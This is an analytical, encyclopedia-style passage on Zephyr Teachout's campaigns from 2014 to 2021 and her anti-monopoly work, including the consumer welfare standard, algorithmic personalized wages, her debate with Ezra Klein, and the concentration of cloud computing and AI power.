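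Observers gave different explanations for why people voted for her. Bamberger and Oswald (2014), who had written a book critical of fracking, pointed to that issue and to corruption. A former Cuomo aide blamed angry state employees, WAMC (2014) reported. Ujifusa (2014), in *Common-Core Discontent Reflected in N.Y. Primary*, described opposition to the Common Core, a set of national school standards, and to the accompanying tests. Richard Brodsky, a former Democratic legislator writing for LSE (2014), a London university, gave more weight to Cuomo's budget cuts and limits on taxes. The county results cannot separate these motives. Many state employees live around Albany, for example, as do people who opposed fracking.

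### Did her vote change Cuomo's policy?

Teachout's supporters could cite New York's fracking ban as evidence that her primary campaign had influenced Cuomo. The state had kept a moratorium in place since 2008 while its agencies studied the risks, and Cuomo had repeatedly put off a decision. He announced the ban on December 17, 2014, three months after the primary and six weeks after he won re-election.

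The New York Times (2014) reported that Cuomo attributed Teachout's strong showing partly to opponents of fracking. He was also thought to want the presidency, and would need the support of his party's left to win it. Her share of the vote therefore plausibly made it politically riskier for him to allow drilling.

But there were other reasons for a ban, most of which predated the primary. The state health department's long-awaited report found the risks too high. In June New York's highest court had ruled that towns could use zoning to keep drillers out, and dozens of communities had already passed bans or moratoriums. According to NRDC, an environmental group that wanted the ban, a Cornell University poll had found that New Yorkers thought by nearly two to one that the risks outweighed the revenue. Wilber (2014) credited both causes named in his title, *Cuomo's choice to ban fracking driven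 by science, politics*.

The timing doesn't support Teachout's case much either. Grist, an environmental magazine, reported a widespread belief in New York politics that Cuomo was delaying the decision until after November to avoid angering either side. If so, he would probably have announced something in December whether or not she had run. Her campaign gave him another reason to choose a ban, but there is no good evidence that he would otherwise have allowed fracking. His promises to the Working Families Party are a clearer case of influence. He made them before the primary, when the danger was a rival on another ballot line in November.

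### Mayday PAC and the 2016 race for Congress

In August 2015 Teachout took over Mayday PAC from Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who had advised Dean. Lessig had helped found it the year before as a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its purpose was to spend heavily to elect politicians who would reduce the influence of money in politics, but most of the candidates it backed in 2014 lost. Teachout was its chief executive and chaired its board for four months, then left in December to run for the House of Representatives.

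She ran in New York's 19th congressional district, which covered much of the Hudson Valley and the Catskills, where she had done well against Cuomo. The Republican incumbent, Chris Gibson, was retiring. Teachout called for a higher minimum wage, lower property taxes, more spending on rural infrastructure and a ban on fracking, and wanted to overturn *Citizens United*. In the June primary she beat Will Yandik, a local farmer and town official, by 13,801 votes to 5,561, winning 71.3% of the vote. Bernie Sanders, both of New York's senators and Cuomo endorsed her.

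Her Republican opponent, John Faso, had lived in the district for decades and had once led his party in the State Assembly. He and his allies attacked Teachout as an outsider. She had moved from Brooklyn to Dutchess County only in March 2015, ten months before announcing her candidacy. The law requires only that House members live in the state when elected, but voters could reasonably ask how well she knew the area.

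Outside groups spent millions of dollars on the race. The hedge fund managers Paul Singer and Robert Mercer gave money to a super PAC that supported Faso, and Teachout challenged Singer to debate her in person. The challenge was a good way to make her point about *Citizens United*, which had protected such spending. Her national following also brought in donations from well beyond the district.

Faso won by 164,800 votes to 138,800, or 54.3% to 45.7%. Under fusion voting, he received almost 30,000 of his votes on the Conservative, Independence and Reform lines, more than his 26,000-vote margin, while Teachout received 15,067 on the Working Families line. The extra lines probably did not decide the race, since most of Faso's minor-party voters would presumably have voted for him if he had appeared only as the Republican.

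It is harder to tell how much the charge of being a newcomer hurt Teachout. She still easily beat a local farmer in the Democratic primary, but the general electorate was more conservative. Donald Trump carried the district by about seven points, after Barack Obama had won it in 2012, so almost any Democrat would have struggled there that year. Antonio Delgado, who had also moved to the district recently, beat Faso in 2018, a much better year for Democrats, which suggests that the national mood mattered more than Teachout's recent arrival.

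### The 2018 race for attorney general

New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman resigned in May 2018 after several women accused him of physical abuse. Teachout, who had been treasurer of the actor Cynthia Nixon's campaign for governor against Cuomo, left that job to run for attorney general. Cuomo endorsed Letitia James, New York City's public advocate (an elected watchdog over city government), and 85% of delegates at the state Democratic convention voted for her. Teachout won about 5% and collected signatures to get on the primary ballot. Congressman Sean Patrick Maloney and Leecia Eve, a former aide to Hillary Clinton and Cuomo, also ran.

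Teachout promised to use the attorney general's office to sue Trump over his business income and force him to sell his companies. She was already one of the lawyers in the emoluments suit against him, which had stalled over whether the plaintiffs had standing. As attorney general, she could have sued on behalf of the state and used its powers over companies that did business there. But every candidate in the primary promised to take on Trump, so her position differed mainly in its legal detail.

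Her differences with James were clearer on Cuomo and on business. Ballotpedia's *New York Attorney General election, 2018 (September 13 Democratic primary)* describes Teachout's plans to revive the Moreland Commission and to investigate whether Cuomo had used state resources for his campaign. James said she would be independent of him despite his support, but did not consider a new commission a priority. Teachout said she couldn't wait to be called the "Sheriff of Wall Street", a title Eliot Spitzer had given himself as attorney general and one James did not want. Teachout wanted antitrust action against Google and Facebook, and was the only one of the four candidates to support New York City's cap on licenses for ride-hailing cars. James objected that yellow taxis often refused to serve communities of color and that Uber and Lyft filled the gap.

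The New York Times, which had thought Teachout too inexperienced in 2014, endorsed her on August 19. Her campaign said it received more than $200,000 in the next five days. The New York Daily News endorsed her a week after the Times, and Sanders did so on September 10. In a debate on August 28, all three rivals attacked her over campaign finance, gun policy and her earlier runs for office, which suggests that they took her seriously.

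The polls show that the endorsement had a modest effect at most. Teachout rose from 13% in Siena's late July poll to 18% in its early September poll. Over the same period Maloney, who was buying far more advertising, rose from 16% to 25%, and James stayed at about 25%. A Change Research poll taken in the last two days before the primary put Teachout at 28%, James at 27% and Maloney at 26%. Because so many voters were undecided until the end, the endorsement may have mattered more than the September poll suggests, but a single late poll is weak evidence.

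Money was less of an obstacle for Teachout than it had been in 2014. She spent about $1.85 million and James about $1.9 million, while Maloney spent more than $5 million and came third, according to Gotham Gazette's *Post-Primary Campaign Finance Filings Show Cuomo’s Already Spent $28 Million*. James also had help that did not appear in her own accounts. In September, Cuomo's campaign transferred about $2.4 million to the state Democratic committee, which was supporting both James and Cuomo's ticket.

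On September 13, James won with 608,308 votes to Teachout's 468,083. Maloney had 379,099 and Eve 52,367. Among votes for the four candidates, James had 40.3% and Teachout 31.0%. Some accounts give 38.5% and 29.7% because they divide by a total about 71,000 larger. The additional ballots are almost certainly blank, void and write-in ballots. The Monroe County Board of Elections' *Democratic Party Primary Certification* (2018), for example, includes blank and void ballots in its "whole number of votes".

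James owed her victory to New York City, where she won 446,404 votes to Teachout's 252,532, according to NYC Election Maps' *2018 Attorney General Democratic Primary* (2020). Subtracting the city's votes from the statewide totals puts Maloney first in the rest of the state with about 228,000, Teachout second with 216,000 and James third with 162,000. Teachout's support was fairly even, at 29% in the city and 34% elsewhere, but she had nothing comparable to James's strong support in the mostly Black neighborhoods of central Brooklyn that James had represented on the City Council.

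Teachout and Maloney, who both campaigned on independence from Cuomo, together won 56% of the vote. Either might still have lost to James in a two-way race, since Maloney had endorsed Cuomo for re-election and many of his voters may have preferred James to Teachout. Nixon's result against Cuomo on the same day is a better measure of discontent with the governor. She spent about $2.2 million and won 34.4%, almost the same share as Teachout in 2014. Turnout had risen sharply since then, but the share of Democrats willing to vote for a challenger from the left had barely changed. Teachout had shown how large that share was in 2014, but there is little sign that she increased it.

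James won the general election with 62% of the vote. In 2022 she sued Trump and his company for fraud under state law on business conduct rather than the Constitution's emoluments clauses.

### The short campaign of 2021

Cuomo resigned in August 2021, after an investigation overseen by James concluded that he had sexually harassed several women. In October, James announced that she would run for governor, which left the race for attorney general open. Teachout entered it on November 15, with support from Lessig and from Keith Ellison, the attorney general of Minnesota. She promised to use the office against the power of large technology companies, extending the antitrust plans for Google and Facebook she had announced in 2018.

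She led a crowded field early on. A Data for Progress poll on November 16 and 17 gave her 15%, with Maloney next at 8%, but 48% of voters were undecided and Maloney never entered the race. Her lead may have reflected little more than name recognition from three earlier campaigns.

On December 9 James dropped her bid for governor to seek re-election as attorney general. Teachout withdrew three days later, after a campaign of less than four weeks, and endorsed her, as did the other Democrats who had entered the race. The next month James's office hired Teachout as an adviser.

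## Anti-monopoly work, the Attorney General's office and technology, 2009–2026

### Companies as private governments

Teachout cofounded A New Way Forward in 2009, after the financial crisis and in the same year that she published her article on the anti-corruption principle. The group campaigned to break up the largest banks. She later developed a theory of concentrated economic power with Lina Khan, who went on to chair the Federal Trade Commission, a federal antitrust agency. In *Market Structure and Political Law*, Teachout and Khan (2014) compared what big companies do with what governments do: set policy, regulate markets and collect taxes. They added a catchall category, dominance, a term they took from Justice Brandeis. Bank of America and Exxon, they wrote, govern people's lives in a way that a local ice cream store does not.

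Teachout explained the theory to general readers in *Break 'em Up* (2020), for which Bernie Sanders wrote the foreword. Her clearest example is chicken farming, which she knew from *The Meat Racket*, a book by the journalist Christopher Leonard. Five processors, including Tyson and Perdue, dominate the industry, and a farmer usually has to sell to whichever one controls the region. The farmer owns the chicken houses, often with heavy debts, but the processor chooses the feed, lighting, water and exact dimensions of the buildings, and can stop buying from anyone who disobeys.

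The contracts also forbid farmers from telling their neighbors what they earn. Teachout explained in Fitch's interview *Maximum Profits, Maximum Power* that a processor could send a new feed to 20 farmers and the old one to 400, pay them different rates, and find out how little each farm can survive on. A farmer who has a bad month can't tell whether the cause was bad luck, a mistake or punishment for complaining.

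She sees the same pattern, which she calls "chickenization", at Uber and Amazon. A shoe seller who can't reach enough customers without Amazon has to accept its fees and its ranking of search results. If the shoes cost $50 there and $60 on the seller's own site, customers buy them on Amazon, so in her view Amazon effectively sets the price. Large companies also have something like their own courts, because many employers and all the big cell phone carriers require workers or customers to take disputes to private arbitration, where, she says, the company pays the judge.

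The comparison with government fits a chicken farmer with one buyer and a large debt better than it fits most Amazon shoppers, who can shop elsewhere. Teachout concedes that affecting people's lives is not the same as governing them, and told Fitch that people still need to work out where the line between the two is. Her definition of corruption also left its boundary unclear.

She would rather prevent such power than punish its abuse, just as she prefers capping campaign donations to looking for bribes. She wants Congress to break up dominant companies or make them face real competition. If society needs a single provider, she would have the government regulate it heavily or even nationalize it. She doesn't think that giving people ownership of their data would help, because Tyson could offer a farmer one cent for it and the farmer would have to accept. Nor does she ask customers to boycott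 monopolies. In Publishers Weekly's *The New Antimonopoly Moment* (2020), she compared doing so to boycotting public water.

A breakup would not always help farmers, though. They have to raise chickens fairly close to the plant that slaughters them, so splitting Tyson into regional companies could still leave each farmer with one buyer. Rules on contract terms would probably help those farmers more.

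### The consumer welfare standard

Since about 1980, American courts and agencies have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, judging business conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, usually through price, output and quality. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, was its best-known advocate, and President Reagan's appointees adopted it in the agencies and the courts. Before then, judges had ruled against mergers of fairly small companies to keep industries from becoming concentrated. In 1966, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains was illegal, though together they had only 7.5% of local sales.

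Teachout rejects the standard because it leaves out power. She told Fitch that even if drug monopolists shocked everyone with low prices, the law would still have let them become too strong. On the podcast Future Hindsight, she defined a monopoly as "a private company that has governing power", and in her view low prices do not make private government legitimate. She also blames the standard for much of the growth in inequality since the 1980s. That is harder to show, since trade, technology and the decline of unions were also changing the economy in those decades.

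Her account of the standard is a little unfair. She describes it as a test of whether prices stay low, but it also covers quality and output, and can apply to a company that underpays its suppliers or workers. A dominant employer that holds down wages usually hires fewer people and produces less, which hurts consumers too.

The best argument for the standard is that it gives judges one question, which they can answer with evidence. If they also had to weigh democracy, equality and the survival of small businesses, which often conflict, they could justify almost any result, and companies would not know in advance what was legal. Officials who could break up a company for being too powerful would gain a great deal of power themselves, and a president might use it against critics.

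Large companies also have advantages. They can spread the cost of a warehouse network or a new drug over more customers, and on average they pay better than small ones. Chicken contracts protect farmers from some market risk, because the processor owns the birds and supplies the feed. Teachout acknowledges that size can help labor too, because up to a point, organizing 500 workers may cost a union no more than organizing 200.

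Critics of the consumer welfare standard reply that it is no more neutral than their own approach. *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?*, a Yale Law Journal essay, rejects the idea that consumer welfare is "apolitical", since any antitrust law has to choose whose interests to protect. Steven Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, thinks governments can use antitrust to shift the balance of power without necessarily impeding competition. Both points are reasonable, but neither provides a test that judges could apply. A fixed limit on market share would provide one, and it would fit Teachout's preference for bright-line rules, but it would also lead courts to block some mergers that were good for consumers.

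In 2023 she titled a comment on the federal government's draft merger guidelines "The Death of the Consumer Welfare Standard". The title was premature, because such guidelines explain how the agencies read the law but do not bind judges. She has also called on Congress to overturn the Supreme Court's antitrust precedents, which would be a surer way to end the standard.

### Working for Letitia James

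James's office confirmed on January 24, 2022 that Teachout was joining it (Poggio, 2022, *Zephyr Teachout To Join NY Attorney General's Office*). She took leave from Fordham to become special advisor and senior counsel for economic justice. Her Fordham faculty page dates the job to 2021, but that is almost certainly a mistake, since she was running for James's post until mid-December of that year.

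She probably left between August 2022 and November 2023. Metacast's *Break Up Monopolies* (2022), a podcast listing, still gave her the title in August 2022, but a blog post she wrote in November 2023 mentioned only her Fordham professorship.

The office was then pushing the 21st Century Antitrust Act, which would have made it illegal in New York for a company to abuse a dominant position, a test taken from European law. The State Senate passed the bill on May 25, 2022, but the Assembly did not, according to Gibson Dunn's client summary, *New York Attorney General’s Office Fall Round-Up* (2022). Critics called the bill vague and feared it would harm the state's economy. The effort began before Teachout joined the office. In her statement on joining, quoted in WGXC's *Teachout goes to work for James* (2022), she praised James for having already pushed to modernize the state's antitrust laws.

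In March 2022, weeks after she arrived, the office also asked for public comment on possible rules against price gouging, and it proposed rules a year later. In July 2022 it sued a national pharmacy chain, alleging that the company had restricted how hospitals and clinics in underserved communities could use federal subsidies. As a senior adviser on economic justice, she could have worked on any of this, but her share in it is unknown.

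### Algorithmically personalized wages

Less than three weeks before the appointment, Teachout (2022) had predicted in *When Big Brother Is Your Boss* that within ten years people would come to accept wages that changed constantly and differed from their coworkers', unless someone stopped it. She called these surveillance wages. She expected them because employers had gained power over workers, unions had declined, and companies could now buy software that made decisions from large amounts of personal data.

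She worked the idea out in *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* (2023), an article in the journal Politics & Society, and gave examples in a blog post, *Surveillance Wages* (2023). She distinguishes five forms of pay:

- Pay that follows productivity minute by minute. Amazon tracks its workers' movements and can dock their pay for a long break as it happens.
- Bonuses and demerits, often in the form of a game. Some Amazon warehouses had video games in which good players could earn "Swag Bucks" to spend on purchases.
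- Behavioral pay, which depends on what the employer knows about the person. An employer that bought credit data could offer less to someone in debt, who can't afford to wait for a better job. Teachout admits that this form has the least evidence behind it.
- Dynamic pay, which moves with supply and demand, as when couriers earn more at busy times.
- Pay that varies as an experiment. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, began with a flat rate per item and made small changes until workers could no longer tell how it calculated their pay.

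In a hypothetical example, a delivery company has two identical deliveries, each worth $20 to it, and two couriers. Its software estimates that Ana, who has debts, will accept $8, and that Ben will refuse anything under $11. To hire both at the same wage, the company must pay $11 each, or $22 in total. With personalized offers, it pays $8 and $11, or $19, and saves $3 by paying Ana less. Over 100 deliveries each, Ana earns $800 and Ben earns $1,100 for the same work. If the company passes the savings on to its customers, they benefit from Ana's lower pay, so a test based only on consumer prices would show no harm.

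But personalized pay can create work. Suppose each delivery is worth only $12. The company would make $2 in total by offering both workers $11, but $4 by offering $8, which only Ana would accept. So it would offer $8, and Ben would have no job. With personalized wages, it would hire both and make $5, and Ana would still earn $8.

Teachout objects to the uncertainty as well as the amounts. Like the chicken farmers, workers would not know whether a lower offer was a game, an experiment or a punishment, and she fears they would keep quiet about politics or working conditions to be safe. They would also find it harder to organize if no two workers had the same pay. She proposes that employers, especially large ones, set pay by the job on a structured scale. She also wants bans on collecting some kinds of data, and stronger antitrust enforcement.

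In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Veena Dubal, a law professor who has studied pay in platform work, proposed a restriction that workers could not sign away. Teachout suggests that a ban cover only companies with a controlling market share, according to Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*. Whether to limit a ban this way is an open question. The limit would spare small businesses, but it could miss the problem if hundreds of small employers bought the same software.

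In 2025 Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reported an audit of 500 companies that sell AI systems for managing workers. The audit suggests that traditional employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail already use automated monitoring and decision-making, so Teachout was probably right about the direction of change. But a study of sellers can't show how many employers let the software set pay, or how much coworkers' wages have diverged. Her ten-year prediction runs until January 2032, and constantly changing pay still seems far from normal outside gig work.

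### The argument with Ezra Klein

In 2025 Teachout argued with others on the left about what was holding the country back. *Abundance*, by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, blames zoning, slow procedures and the habits of liberal government for the shortage of housing, railways and clean energy. In her Washington Monthly review, *An Abundance of Ambiguity* (2025), Teachout wrote that she could not tell whether they wanted something sensible but modest, like zoning reform, or deregulation in general. Half of the ten biggest American cities, she wrote, already had building rules fairly close to those the book recommends. She also disliked its focus on moving people to New York and San Francisco. She blamed monopoly and finance for the decline of places like Milwaukee, Des Moines and Cleveland, which were among the 25 richest metropolitan areas in the mid-1960s.

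She and Klein debated it on his podcast on April 29, with Saikat Chakrabarti, a candidate for Congress. In *Abundance and the Left*, Klein pressed her on a RAND finding that publicly subsidized housing in California cost more than four times as much per square foot as market-rate housing in Texas. Teachout agreed that zoning was a problem. She also suspected that the homebuilding and construction supply industries were too concentrated, but did not know whether concentration differed between the two states. She said building in upstate New York cost only 10% to 20% more than in Texas, partly because more workers belonged to unions, which she thought was good. None of this explains California's costs, and Klein had the stronger argument on this point.

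She did better on hearing aids. She said that about five companies controlled the market and used the government's long public comment period to delay cheaper over-the-counter sales. Klein could accept the example, since he also thinks that complicated procedures help powerful interests. But he would simplify the procedures, while Teachout would go after the companies that exploit them.

Klein also pointed out that rich interests often oppose each other, as when private companies want to build power lines for clean energy and other wealthy groups try to stop them. Teachout answered that a system in which oligarchs fight each other is still broken, and that a powerful ally on one issue will demand a veto on the next. She had seen this on the Dean campaign, when the staff wanted to publish a policy on open-source software and somebody ran it by Microsoft's general counsel first.

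Klein asked what anti-monopoly politics could not solve. Teachout named racism and toxins in water, then immediately thought of a way monopoly might affect the water too. She claimed that people who started asking about power would find it in more places than they expected, not that monopoly explained everything. That is a reasonable way to begin an investigation, but she still had to show that monopoly was a major cause of the problems in housing.

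### Cloud computing, electricity and AI

Most of Teachout's writing on AI is about the companies and equipment behind it. In *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, a June column for The Nation, Teachout (2025) objected to the word "cloud" because it makes a physical industry sound weightless. Businesses now keep most of their data on someone else's servers, and she wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of this market. Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, put their shares of revenue at 29%, 20% and 13%, for a total of 62%. This is slightly less than she claimed, but the market is still very concentrated.

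She based much of her case on a report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group on whose board she sat when *Break 'Em Up* came out. According to the report, the three companies hide their prices, charge customers different amounts for the same service and make it hard to switch. Teachout added that they were using their position to shut out competitors in AI, and that the collapse of any one of them could close hospitals. She endorsed the report's remedies: equal access for all customers, public control of rates, and eventually a forced sale of the companies' cloud interests.

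It is less certain whether the cloud companies are shutting out AI rivals. Tan and Thelen (2026), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, agree that these companies form a "choke point" in the economy, but find that they have moved from dominating their partners to collaborating with them. An AI developer may gain from such a partnership and still depend on its partner for computing power. A rule guaranteeing equal access would address that dependence directly, but a forced sale might not, because developers could find it just as hard to leave the cloud business's new owner.

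In *Americans Are Being Bled Dry by Hidden Taxes* (April 2026), Teachout blamed rising electricity bills on three private "taxes": the cost of supplying AI, overcharging by utilities with local monopolies, and the rise in gas prices after Trump's attack on Iran. She wrote that wholesale prices had risen by well over 250% in high-demand areas such as those with new data centers. This makes an extreme figure sound typical, because Bloomberg had found increases near data centers of "as much as" 267% since 2020, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *One Affordability Battle After Another*. Household bills also include the cost of the grid, so they rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices.

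Her more important claim, that ordinary customers are paying for AI, has better support. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) examined nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and describes how utilities can shift data centers' costs to other customers through general rates and secret contracts. It also expresses doubt about the utilities' assurances that those customers were protected.

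Teachout proposes that states and cities build their own solar, wind and water power, with batteries, and stop utilities from merging. Local power would be less exposed to wars and would give communities a say in their energy supply. But it would lose some advantages of scale, since large solar farms usually produce electricity more cheaply than small ones.

Local control also creates a difficulty that had come up in the argument with Klein. She told him that local rules were holding up about 400 solar and wind projects, and blamed the oil industry for stirring up opposition. A year later she praised local fights against data centers as proof that people wanted to take part in energy decisions. Towns can use the same powers to block either kind of project. She can reasonably prefer solar panels to data centers, but then her argument depends on which projects are good as well as on who decides.

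She has also defended state and local power over AI itself. When Trump proposed a national framework in March 2026 that would override state laws, she argued in a post on X that the country should not have one "of any kind". The Nation reported that she wanted federal laws, but not ones that stopped states from passing their own.

That June, in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, Teachout (2026) found a historical precedent in the American Revolution. She began with the British East India Company, which Parliament had allowed to command armies and collect taxes in India. By the 1770s it was deep in debt and had 17 million pounds of unsold tea. A picture caption called today's opponents of data centers the heirs of the Boston Tea Party. The history supports her case against the consumer welfare standard, because the law that provoked the protest made the company's tea cheaper. But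 it also helps her critics, since some of the angriest colonists were merchants and smugglers who stood to lose business.

Her next book, *Anti-Monopoly*, is due from The New Press on January 5, 2027. The publisher describes it as a 176-page political book about the rise of the anti-monopoly movement, with examples from AI, farming, health care and energy. Its heroes include Khan, the blueberry farmer Hugh Kent, who fought the berry company Driscoll's, and Doha Mekki, who took on Google. The publisher also presents it as an answer to books from the abundance movement that it says propose to "remove local democracy". Klein would probably object to that description, since he had complained on his podcast about procedures that favor people who know when the planning meeting is.
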